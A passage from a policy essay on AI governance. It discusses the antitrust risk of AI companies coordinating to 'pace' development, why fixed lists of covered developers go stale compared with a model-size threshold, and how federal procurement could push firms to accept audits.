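Having so few companies also creates a legal problem, because competitors who meet to agree on limits can look like a cartel. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law requiring the same controls would be safer for the companies than a private agreement.

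Lists also go out of date. A list of the leading developers made at the end of 2022 would have left out xAI and DeepSeek, which did not exist yet. BIS moved from listing names to an ownership test because it could not keep up with new subsidiaries. A government could likewise start with six names and add any company that trains a model above a certain size.

Naming more companies helps only if they accept the duties. The ozone treaty's members pressured outsiders by refusing to trade the restricted chemicals with them, but a company loses nothing by staying out of the accord. The American government could change that by buying AI only from companies that agree to the audits. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell a great deal to federal agencies, would then have a strong reason to sign, but DeepSeek would not.
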